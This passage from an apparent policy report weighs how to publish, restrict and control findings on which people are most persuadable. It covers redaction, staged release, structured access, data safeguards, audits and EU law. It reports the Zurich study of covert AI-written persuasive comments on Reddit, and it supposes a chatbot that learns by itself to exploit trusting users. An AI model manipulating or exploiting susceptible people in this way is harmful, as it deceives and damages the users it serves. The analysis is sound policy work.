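People who worry about publication may be too pessimistic. *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (Clark, Graso and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two studies with 1,865 American adults. Participants read about potentially controversial research, such as a finding that women early in their careers benefit more from male mentors than from female ones. Some chose which responses to the research they would support, and the others guessed what share of American adults would support each.

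The guessers overestimated support for harmful responses, such as withdrawing help from a community, and underestimated support for helpful ones, such as funding more research. The error persisted in the second study even though, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, the five most accurate guessers won $100 gift cards. The people who overestimated harm most were more likely to favour censoring research.

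This evidence applies fairly well to one possible harm of a persuadability finding, which is that the public will look down on a group described as gullible. Such contempt does the most damage when many people share it, and Clark and colleagues measured how many people would support harmful responses. An editor who expects widespread contempt may be overestimating it, just as the guessers overestimated support for harmful responses.

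Survey evidence about how people would respond to such a finding applies poorly to fraud. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 would use the finding to steal. A random sample of 1,865 people would have only a 17% chance of including one of them, and that person would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. The other 9,999 could all respond generously without stopping the theft. So even if people overestimate how many others would respond badly, an editor can still underestimate the harm a few could do.

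Clark and colleagues studied the general public, and Clark told the Association for Psychological Science that she wanted to find out how the results apply to journal editors and reviewers. Until that is known, it would be wrong to assume that editors are equally pessimistic, or that training has rid them of pessimism. An editor can guard against either error by asking a bank and a charity what they would do with the finding, and by estimating the number of extra victims instead of relying on a feeling that the paper is dangerous.

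### What secrecy leaves with companies

A company that withholds a finding still has it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a large platform is often the defender most likely to discover useful knowledge for itself, so publication adds little to its defences. They are describing a platform that protects its users from outsiders. When the finding is about who is most persuadable, the platform may also be the persuader. Secrecy then leaves the knowledge with the organisation best placed to exploit it and keeps it from the people who might object.

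Regulators have the most to lose if these findings go unpublished. An auditor testing whether a chatbot treats some users worse has to decide which kinds of users to imitate. Without published research, the auditor would have to guess, while the companies could look up the answer. After reading Sharma and colleagues, the auditor could start with people who treat the AI as an authority or have become attached to it, and could ask other companies to report how often such conversations go wrong.

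Publication helps only if someone can act on it. A regulator who learns that trusting users are easier to persuade may achieve little without the power to demand data or penalise companies. Outsiders also can't fully check what companies publish, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can rerun these analyses on the same conversations. A company could also leave out embarrassing findings.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a dangerous result will soon appear elsewhere anyway, and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Fraudsters would have an enormous new source of victims if every company published the list of its most persuadable users. But if every company kept even its general findings secret, the public would learn about the problem mainly from leaks and lawsuits. Strict rules against publication would also affect companies unequally,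 because a company that profits from its most persuadable users already has little reason to publish anything about them.

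## Deciding what to publish, and to whom

A finding about who is most persuadable can be published in full, shared in part or with selected people, or withheld entirely. The invented chatbot company could publish its result about trusting users but withhold the program that scores them, or it could let a bank look up scores for the bank's own customers. The table lists the options from most open to most closed.

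| Option | In its favour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including the scoring model | Anyone can check the work and build on it | Fraudsters get a tool they couldn't have built |
| Publish effect sizes, keep the model | Researchers can judge the result, and regulators know what to test | Readers with suitable data can rebuild a rough version |
| Publish the general result only | It reaches relatives, charities and designers | Readers can't check it, and may overestimate it |
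| Let approved users query the model (structured access) | Banks can use the scores without holding the model | Someone must vet the users, and any of them may leak |
| Tell affected bodies privately | Defenders get a head start | Often nobody is clearly responsible |
| Delay | Defenders have time to prepare | The time passes and nobody prepares |
| Publish nothing | The paper gives fraudsters no help | The company keeps the knowledge, and the result may get out anyway |

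An editor can combine these options, for instance by printing the effect sizes now while a bank tests the model.

### What dual-use rules cover

Rules on dual-use research seldom settle what to publish about persuadability, or who should see it, because most of them cover only biology. In July 2026 the American government replaced its dual-use policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy bans federal funding for research that makes a virus, toxin or other biological agent more dangerous, and requires independent review of research that might. Its list of outcomes includes making a human population more susceptible, but only to a biological agent. A study of which people a chatbot can persuade involves no such agent, so neither the ban nor the review applies.

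Even biologists keep a good deal of freedom over what they publish. The policy directs institutions not to release information that would compromise national security, but it only suggests that editors consider a stricter review for risky manuscripts. ASPR, the government's health preparedness office, adds in its summary of the policy that it isn't meant to impede publishing basic or applied research.

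UKRI, the main British research funder, also limits its rules to biology, as the title of its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* shows. The European Commission's advice to grant applicants, *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021), is broader. It lists "social, behavioural or genetic profiling technologies" that someone could misuse to stigmatise, harass or intimidate people, as well as knowledge that criminals could use. A persuadability scoring model fits both descriptions. Applicants with such a project have to explain how they will reduce the risk, and the note suggests publishing only part of the results as one option. These requirements don't apply to companies without EU funding.

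German guidance fits persuadability findings best. In *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (2022), the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and the DFG, the country's main research funder, mention that psychological research could support the manipulation of individuals. They are most concerned about results that others could directly misuse to do significant harm, including harm to people's property, freedom or dignity. A model that scores people by how likely they are to fall for fraud would probably meet that test. The finding that trusting people are easier to persuade probably wouldn't, because a fraudster would still have to find them.

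More than 120 German institutions have a committee or a commissioner to advise on such cases. Leopoldina and DFG's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* includes a practice case close to a persuadability finding, about a study of which character traits make young people especially susceptible to radicalisation by extremist material. The results could guide deradicalisation programmes or help terrorist groups recruit. The two bodies give no verdict, but a psychology journal had already published the study in 2021.

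Most editors will therefore have to decide without a rule, and many will have had little practice. A scholar of military coups writes in Duck of Minerva's *The “Dual-Use” Dilemma in Policy Engagement* (2020) that awareness of the problem is high in the life sciences, although social science can also have dangerous unintended uses. Controlling publication also can't replace controlling what persuaders do. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* argues that if the institutions that regulate propaganda are weak, it matters little whether propagandists use neuroscience.

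### Leaving out the details

Many editors will be tempted to publish the conclusion and leave out the details. Biologists came close to doing this with two papers on bird flu. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see those details would get them separately.

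Nobody set up a workable way to do that. It would have meant deciding who qualified in many countries and stopping those people from passing on the details. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta months earlier. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reversed its advice in March after reading revised manuscripts, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air hadn't died of the virus. The board had also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

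The board had given its first advice before it clearly understood the danger. An ethics board could make the same mistake if it read that trusting users are the easiest to persuade but didn't ask how much easier they are. The H5N1 case also shows that an editor should confirm a restricted route exists before removing anything from a paper. Outside advice may be hard to get. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, critics of the American system note that researchers seldom consulted the board on difficult experiments, and that it stopped offering such help after the H5N1 dispute.

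Redacting details protects less in research on persuadability than in research on bird flu. Knowing that some mutations let bird flu spread between ferrets doesn't reveal which mutations they are. But if a paper reports only that trusting people are easier to persuade, a reader may be able to use a language model to pick out such people from their messages, and might be able to estimate the withheld numbers with simulated participants.

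Redaction also makes a paper harder to check. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that 32 journal editors called in 2003 for withholding data that could aid the development of biological weapons, but also wanted papers to contain enough detail for independent verification. These two aims conflict less for a persuadability finding than in biology, because a journal can publish the result of an independent rerun without publishing the model.

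Effect sizes are usually worth publishing. A fraudster mostly wants to know which trait to look for, and he can already learn that from a general statement of the finding. The effect size shows how much difference the trait makes, and if that is only 0.7 points on a 100-point opinion scale, it may well discourage him. Without the effect size, readers could mistake a small difference for a large one.

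An editor should be more careful with a ranking of the features a scoring model relies on. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, describes an organisation that misjudges which parts of its research are safe to publish, and a student who then reconstructs the system from those parts. Publishing a list of the top features with their cut-offs would be likely to cause such an accident, because a reader could turn the list into a working rule without any training data.

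### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets researchers see what happens before they release more. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI at first released only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

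In the meantime, OpenAI shared larger versions with a few outside research groups. Cornell University researchers found that people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. The comparison showed how much the remaining stages would add to the risk. But the delay couldn't last, because OpenAI had published its method. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own full-size copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing.

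By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was somewhat reassuring about spam, because people notice and report it. A similar lack of evidence after the release of a persuadability finding would be much less reassuring, because its victims would rarely have anything to report. A company that publishes a profile first and considers releasing the model later can't undo either step, and it should make the model's release depend on a test, such as how much the model improves on the lists fraudsters can already buy.

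Partnership on AI distinguishes several ways to delay publication. Researchers can wait until protective measures are ready, wait for an event such as another group coming close to the same result, announce a fixed publication date, or promise only to reconsider on a certain date. A fixed publication date gives others a deadline and makes it harder for a company to bury an embarrassing finding. Partnership on AI also warns that a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system without protections.

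Delaying publication makes sense if someone needs the time to prepare. For example, the chatbot company might need two months to add a warning like the one that roughly halved opinion change in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. If nobody is preparing, the delay only postpones the harm and any benefit to relatives and charities.

### Telling affected bodies first

AI companies have had to decide how to disclose a very different hazard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

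They told the public to respond by moving faster to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. In July, Anthropic had been much more open about two other attacks. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a way to weaken a new signature scheme called HAWK and an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

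The December announcement could be useful without the details because a replacement already existed. Someone who runs a website can switch to it knowing only that the old cryptography is weak. With a persuadability finding, though, the details that help defenders are often the same ones that help fraudsters. If the chatbot company announced only that it knew which of its users were most persuadable, a woman worried about her father wouldn't learn whether he was one of them.

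It is also harder to know whom to tell. Partnership on AI points out that someone who finds a bug in a program can report it to the maker, but realistic fake video exploits human vision, which has no maker to notify. Researchers could tell others who work on detecting fake video, but anyone can claim to do that work, and checking takes effort. Asking around for the right people can also reveal that the hazard exists.

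A finding about who is persuadable has an obvious recipient when it concerns a particular product. An auditor who discovers that a chatbot gives worse advice to gullible users should first tell its developer, who can retrain it. The auditor should also set a publication date, as computer security researchers commonly do, because the developer may want to keep the finding secret. If the finding is that recently bereaved people are easier to deceive over the telephone, there is no product to fix, and private disclosure would leave out most of the people who could help.

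Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The same applies to a persuadability finding that any large platform could make from its own records. Keeping such a finding secret may then give defenders only a few months, and the value of the delay depends on how they use it.

### Sharing with approved users

Structured access suits scoring models, because banks can use individual scores and the public mostly can't. The invented town shows how much the method of sharing matters. Suppose again that the fraudster can make 5,000 calls and that a bank's warning stops half the payments from people on the list. Six banks each serve a sixth of the town's customers, and each has a 1% chance of leaking whatever it holds.

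| Situation | Victims |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the list | 10 |
| The banks have it and nothing leaks | 7 |
| The banks have it and the whole list leaks | 60 |
| The banks have it and one bank's sixth of it leaks | about 15 |

If every bank holds the whole list, the chance that at least one leaks it is $1 - 0.99^6$, or 5.9%. The expected number of victims is then about 10.1, so sharing the list does slightly more harm than good. If each bank can see only its own customers' scores, the expected number falls to about 7.5. The leak rate is invented, but the comparison shows that a plan to "share it with trusted partners" is too vague unless it specifies how many partners will receive the data and how much each one could leak.

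Somebody also has to decide who counts as trusted. A large bank can easily prove its identity, but a two-person charity for older people may struggle to, although it could be just as useful. Partnership on AI warns that vetting takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping. A company may also restrict access to protect its commercial advantage while claiming to protect the public. An ethics board can test such a claim by asking whether the company still uses the model to sell things.

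### Publishing nothing

The University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI-written comments on the ChangeMyView forum chose in 2025 not to publish their study, for reasons that had little to do with the danger of the results. Their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post a comment from an AI that saw only the post, one that also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, or one that had learned from earlier comments that changed minds on the forum. Another language model guessed the personal details from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments.

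| Comment | Share that changed the writer's view | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI without them | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments on the forum | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal details added only about one percentage point, although the comparison with human comments looks alarming. The researchers excluded 583 posts that were later deleted, which left 478. If those were split about evenly among the kinds of comment, a gap between any two kinds would have to be about eight points to be statistically significant. The study therefore can't rule out a useful gain from tailoring, and it didn't test targeting.

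The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The accounts used invented identities, and the forum's rules banned AI-written comments. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking that rule, that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they falsely told the AI that the forum's users had given informed consent.

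Before the study began, the university's ethics committee told the researchers that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the committee's decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand, as Retraction Watch reported in a follow-up.

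The dispute mixed two reasons for not publishing: readers might misuse the result, and publication would reward researchers who had wronged people to get it. The moderators relied on the second reason, fearing that publication would encourage more unethical experiments, as The Decoder reported. That argument is serious, but it applies equally to a harmless finding. An ethics board that separates the two reasons can punish the misconduct and still ask whether the public needs the result.

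Withholding a paper works much better when nobody outside the team has seen a draft. In this case, the researchers removed public access to their write-up, but Retraction Watch replaced its link with a copy it had saved. Anyone hoping to manipulate a forum can still read the numbers and a diagram of the method, while scientists who want to know whether the missing 583 posts biased the result have no full paper to examine.

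### Harm to a group's reputation

A persuadability finding can also hurt people even if no fraudster targets them. If newspapers report that a religious or ethnic group is gullible, others may respect its members less, or relatives and officials may start making decisions for them. *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*, an August 2022 editorial in *Nature Human Behaviour*, addressed this kind of harm. It noted that ethics rules protect research participants but had contained little about the groups that research describes. Under the journal's guidance, editors can ask for changes to a paper, or in rare cases reject it, if it could undermine the dignity or rights of a group defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex, religion or age.

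The psychologist Steven Pinker responded that the journal had become the enforcer of a political creed, and said he would no longer review for it, publish in it or cite it. Bo Winegard argued in the magazine *Quillette* that the guidance would let editors suppress true but unwelcome findings. The critics have a point about vague wording, because the guidance covers content that people could reasonably *perceive* as undermining a group's dignity, and two careful editors could easily disagree about that. Clark and colleagues' finding that people overestimated public support for harmful responses to research is another reason not to rely on an editor's fears.

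The guidance is still useful for the way a paper describes people. "Older people are gullible" is an insult, and it claims more than any single experiment could show. "This chatbot moved people over 70 one point more than it moved younger people" is fairer and more accurate. But better wording doesn't stop a fraudster from using the finding. An editor therefore needs to ask separately whether a paper encourages contempt for a group and whether it helps someone steal from them. People who trust chatbots don't face much discrimination as a group, so in the invented example the question about theft matters more.

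### Deciding before the result exists

The arguments over H5N1 and the Zurich experiment both began after the researchers had done the work, when the people involved had careers and reputations at stake. In 2021, Partnership on AI published six recommendations intended to start such discussions earlier. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to treat discussion of its consequences as a normal part of a paper. It asked research leaders to review those consequences sooner and to commend staff who spot bad ones. It also asked journals and conferences to consider consequences in peer review and to create a separate review for risky papers.

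These recommendations improve the process, but an editor can't use them to determine which papers are too risky. They also have a drawback, because a published discussion of possible harms might give someone ideas. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers could submit the discussion with the paper but leave it out of the published version. That seems sensible for a persuadability finding, because a reviewer needs to know how a swindler might use the result and most readers don't.

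The *Living Framework*, from the research organisation RAND, has researchers complete one risk form before a project's approval and another within eight weeks of the start, then repeat both at the end. An AI system that can design and run its own experiments could produce a hazardous finding well before the second form is due. An ethics board could instead require the system to stop and alert a person as soon as it finds that a message works much better on some people than on others. The board can also decide in advance who may see that alert, because restricting the paper later will do little if the alert has already gone automatically to twenty engineers and a sales team.

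### A decision table

The German guidance for ethics committees covers whether a risk is new or could arise from published work, how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it would do, whether countermeasures exist, and what harm would come from not doing the research. Those questions work for persuadability findings too, but the first question should be whether the finding is true.

| Question | Favours openness | Favours restriction |
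|---|---|---|
| Validity: did it hold in a randomised comparison, on unseen data? | Yes, but it makes little difference to anyone's behaviour | Yes, and the effect is large |
| Novelty: what could a fraudster already learn or buy? | Textbooks or old victim lists give him as much | Nothing available comes close |
| Usability: how many steps separate it from a list of names? | He would need a survey or private records | He could run it on public data |
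| Victims: how many more people would lose something, and how much? | Few people, or small shifts of opinion | Many people, or life savings |
| Defensive value: who would act differently, and what do they need? | Many people, who need only the general result | A few organisations, which need scores |

If the finding doesn't satisfy the first question, the editor should ask for a better test and postpone the other questions. After that, it helps to answer the questions separately for each form of the knowledge. RAND's framework combines probability and impact on a five-by-five grid to place a project in one of four risk groups. A single rating for the whole chatbot project would hide the difference between its general statement, which is fairly safe, and its scoring model, which may not be.

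Suppose the company's second product is a model, trained on records of past fraud, that predicts from people's public posts who would pay a fraudster. In the invented town, the model produces the list that includes 60% of the people who would pay.

| Question | Finding that trusting users move 2.7 points, against an average of 2.0 | Scoring model for fraud victims |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Credible if it holds for users whose data the company locked away | Credible if it predicts payments it wasn't trained on |
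| Novelty | The direction is familiar, and only the number is new | High, since few fraudsters have enough victims to train one |
| Usability | Low outside the company, because outsiders must guess who is trusting | High, because anyone can collect public posts |
| Victims | Probably few, though opinion change is a poor guide to payments | 110 more for every 5,000 calls, losing $1,000 each |
| Defensive value | Relatives, designers and regulators can use it as it stands | Mostly banks, some of which could build their own from payment records |
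| Decision | Publish the finding, its effect sizes and the log of traits tested; keep the trust scores and the scoring program | Keep the model and its top features private; let each bank query its own customers |

The company should still tell the public something about the fraud model. People can't protect themselves from a risk they have never heard of, and a regulator may want to know how much public posts reveal. In this case, the obvious body to tell first is the platform that hosts the posts, because it can make them harder to collect in bulk. The company could give the platform a fixed period to do that, then publish that such a model works and roughly how well, without naming the features it uses.

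Different facts could change either decision. If a broker already sold a list that yielded 115 victims in 5,000 calls, the new model would add only five more victims, and keeping it secret would achieve little. If people's trust in chatbots were obvious from their public posts and predicted payments as well as opinions, the general statement about users who trust chatbots would need almost as much care as the model.

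## Controlling the data, the scoring models and their use

If the invented chatbot company publishes the finding that trusting users are easier to persuade, it can't stop readers from using it. Keeping the finding private doesn't protect those users from the company's own systems either, since a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to single them out even if nobody has written the finding down. Lasting control therefore has to cover the conversations, the models built from them, and how companies may use either on people.

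### Conversations used for advertising

Two of the largest chatbot companies now use conversations to choose advertisements. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would, in most regions, use people's chats with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might start to see advertisements for hiking boots. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers users' prompts, the AI's replies, the actions users request and their feedback.

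OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and "Go" plans. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

| | Meta | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What helps to choose the advertisement | Chats with Meta AI, alongside activity such as posts and likes | The current conversation, past chats and past responses to advertisements |
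| Sensitive subjects | Chats about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership don't affect advertisements | No advertisements near subjects such as health, mental health or politics |
| What users can do | Adjust their advertising preferences | Switch off personalisation, delete their advertising data, pay for a plan without advertisements, or accept fewer free messages |

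Meta's users can't opt out of having their AI chats used to personalise ads, according to The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads*. In October 2025, 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to investigate and suspend the plan. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) gives their case.

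The two companies exclude sensitive subjects, but this doesn't exclude susceptible people. A widow who asks how to close her late husband's bank account reveals that she is recently bereaved without mentioning health or politics. Neither company's list of exclusions includes trust in the chatbot, which may show in every message.

Neither announcement mentions scoring users for persuadability, but a company that sells advertising next to a chatbot can easily collect the data it would need to do so. According to The Keyword, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers to measure how well their advertisements work. If a company also withheld an advertisement from a random part of its audience, a common way of showing clients that advertising works, it would have users' chats as $X$, purchases with the advertisement as $Y(1)$ and purchases without it as $Y(0)$. A program trained to predict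 the extra purchases the advertisement causes would be a scoring model, even if the company called it something else.

OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. These promises help protect privacy, but an advertiser can still benefit from users' susceptibility, because OpenAI's software can find susceptible users without telling the advertiser who they are. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the advertising test had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures are averages, so they could stay flat even if a small group of users bought things they later regretted.

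### Limiting access

The most obvious safeguard is restricting access to the data. A custodian can log every query, require two people to approve any export and let a bank look up only its own customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new AI laws, lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased models. A program that scores people for persuadability should be guarded just as carefully, even if it fits on a memory stick.

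These measures work against intruders and employees acting alone. They do much less against a company that decides to sell. Epsilon's staff already had access to the names they supplied to fraudsters.

Approved users can also copy a model without downloading it. If the model relies on ten yes-or-no features, there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible profiles, and someone who submits each one once will have the model's score for every possible person. The custodian should therefore accept queries only about real customers and limit each user's daily queries.

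The theft of a list is hard to notice because the original is still there. Adding decoys, which are invented people with working telephone numbers, can help detect it. If 100 of the 5,000 entries on the invented town's list are decoys, a fraudster who calls 100 entries at random has an 87% chance of reaching at least one. Giving each bank different decoys would also show which bank had leaked the list. Decoys don't help if the thief instead takes the model and uses it to score people whose data comes from another source.

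### Aggregates and retention

A company can also refuse to release figures about groups smaller than some minimum, such as 40 people. This protects individual scores only if the groups don't overlap. Suppose 50 customers of a bank branch have an average score of 2.00. One of them leaves, and the average for the other 49 is 1.98. The total has fallen from 100 to 97.02, so the customer who left had a score of 2.98. Even with a minimum of 1,000, the same subtraction would work on larger groups. The usual remedies are to round the figures, add a little random noise or refuse the second query. The custodian can test these remedies by paying someone to try to extract the scores of test accounts.

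Minimum group sizes protect privacy much better than they prevent exploitation. A fraudster doesn't need to know anyone's exact score if he can buy an advertisement aimed at the 5,000 most persuadable people in town. OpenAI mentions "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", which should stop an advertiser from aiming at a handful of people but may not stop one from aiming at a large group of trusting users.

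Deleting data limits how much a thief or a future owner of the company can get. If a company flags 1,000 newly bereaved users each week and keeps the flags for a year, a single theft exposes 52,000 people. Keeping the flags for only four weeks reduces that to 4,000. The harm falls less sharply than the number of people exposed, because those 4,000 are the most recently bereaved and probably the most valuable to a fraudster. For temporary states like grief, it would be safer not to record the flag unless a safeguard depends on it.

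Deletion also has to cover everything someone could use to rebuild the scores. An employee can recalculate deleted scores from saved chats, and a company that keeps the scoring model can still score new users even after deleting the chats. A tester can check whether deletion worked by searching the live systems, backups and training files for an old test account.

This conflicts with the need to check the finding, which may require data that the company locked away at the start. The company could leave that data with an independent custodian until a fixed date. It can keep the log of tests indefinitely, since the log needn't contain anything about individuals.

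### Separating research from advertising

A safety team may have good reasons to find vulnerable users, and an advertising team could make money from the same list. Keeping the two uses apart requires separate databases and staff, and a rule that no persuadability score may be used in advertising, pricing or product design. The rule prevents people from reusing the research, but it can't prevent advertising software from discovering the same pattern by itself.

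The company can test for both problems by creating pairs of matching test accounts and giving one account in each pair a falsely high score in the research database only. If the high-scoring accounts start to see more loan advertisements than their matches, someone is using the research scores, because the accounts are otherwise alike.

If the test accounts get equal treatment but real users with high scores still see more loan advertisements, something other than the scores is causing the difference. Those users may ask about money more often, or the advertising software may have learned who responds without using the scores. The separation would then have worked as intended but protected no one, and the company would need to examine how its systems affect people.

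### Auditing how a system treats people

An outside auditor can test a chatbot by posing as different kinds of user and comparing its answers. The rarer the bad behaviour, the more conversations this takes. If a chatbot gives exploitative advice in 1% of its conversations with gullible users, an auditor posing as a gullible user needs about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who doesn't know which users the chatbot singles out would need about 300 conversations for each kind of user worth testing.

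The company itself can do better, because it has data on outcomes. It could sort users by persuadability and run another randomised test, switching off personalisation for part of each group. Within each group, it could then compare users with and without personalisation on how much they spend, how often they ask for refunds and how often they complain. The test needs to be randomised because persuadable users might spend more just because they use the product more. If personalisation raises monthly spending by $1 among ordinary users and by $9 among the most persuadable, the system is earning its money mainly from susceptible people. Refunds and complaints would help to show whether they are happy with what they bought.

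One problem is that the company has to score its users to find out whether it is exploiting them. European law already deals with a similar problem. The European Union's 2026 amendments to its AI Act added Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to look for bias in AI systems. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. They must restrict reuse, document who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

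Persuadability isn't in itself one of the law's sensitive categories, so a company that scores users for trust wouldn't automatically have to follow these conditions. They would still make a good template for an audit, except for the ban on sharing, which would keep out an independent auditor. To get around this, the auditor could write the tests and plant the test accounts while the company runs the analysis on its own machines.

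### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Technical safeguards depend on a company's willingness to use them, but Article 5 of the AI Act also binds unwilling companies. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the article's two bans on harmful influence. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

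The list in point (b) omits most of what a persuadability finding might reveal. Trust in chatbots, loneliness, low self-esteem and a recent bereavement aren't ages or disabilities, and they would be hard to class as social or economic situations. Point (a) may fill part of this gap. The European Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other factors that make people susceptible to influence, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). That description would fit a chatbot that picked out trusting users to deceive them.

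Lawyers disagree about whether a company must intend harm. According to Privacy World, the guidelines require that the company intended significant harm. Paul, Weiss' summary refers to the "objective or effect" of distorting behaviour, which would cover accidents. The second reading is closer to the Act, whose preamble says that a company needn't have intended the harm. The difference matters for a chatbot that has learned to exploit gullible users without being asked. The guidelines don't settle the question because, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*, they aren't binding.

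The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendments left both points unchanged and added two bans, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that produce child abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 5 prohibits ways of influencing people, not finding out who is easy to influence. A company can study persuadability, keep the scores and publish a paper without breaching either point. If it sells the scores to a call centre whose human staff make the calls, it is at least doubtful that an AI system has manipulated anyone.

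### EU data protection

Persuadability scores fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, which includes scoring how persuadable they are. A company may profile people if it has a legal ground, such as consent, but it may not reuse their data for a purpose incompatible with the original one or keep the data longer than it needs to. People can ask to see the data a company holds on them and can stop it from profiling them for direct marketing.

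These rules give legal force to several of the safeguards above, especially retention limits and the separation of research from advertising. Stricter conditions apply to listed kinds of data, including health, religion and political opinions, but gullibility isn't listed. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. European regulators suggested in 2018 guidance that targeted advertising usually doesn't have such a significant effect, but that it might when a company repeatedly shows loan advertisements to someone in financial difficulty.

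A general finding about users who are trusting isn't personal data, so once a company has lawfully worked it out, the GDPR doesn't restrict whom the company tells. Consent is also a weak protection for people who agree to things easily. In the Sky Betting case, the English Court of Appeal, applying a version of the same law, held that the gambler's vulnerability was irrelevant to whether he had consented.

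The EU is revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not always count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The GDPR might then not have covered a file of scores listed under code numbers if its buyer couldn't link the numbers to names. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They would also allow companies to train AI on sensitive data under new safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position then, so the existing rules still applied.

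### Political advertising and large platforms

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It lets advertisers use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, even with consent. So a campaign couldn't lawfully buy the invented company's list of trusting users and target them with online advertisements. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU.

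The targeting rules cover only online advertisements. A campaign that repeated the Michigan mailing with a list of persuadable voters would have to comply with the GDPR, but not with these rules. The rules also don't apply to someone selling loans.

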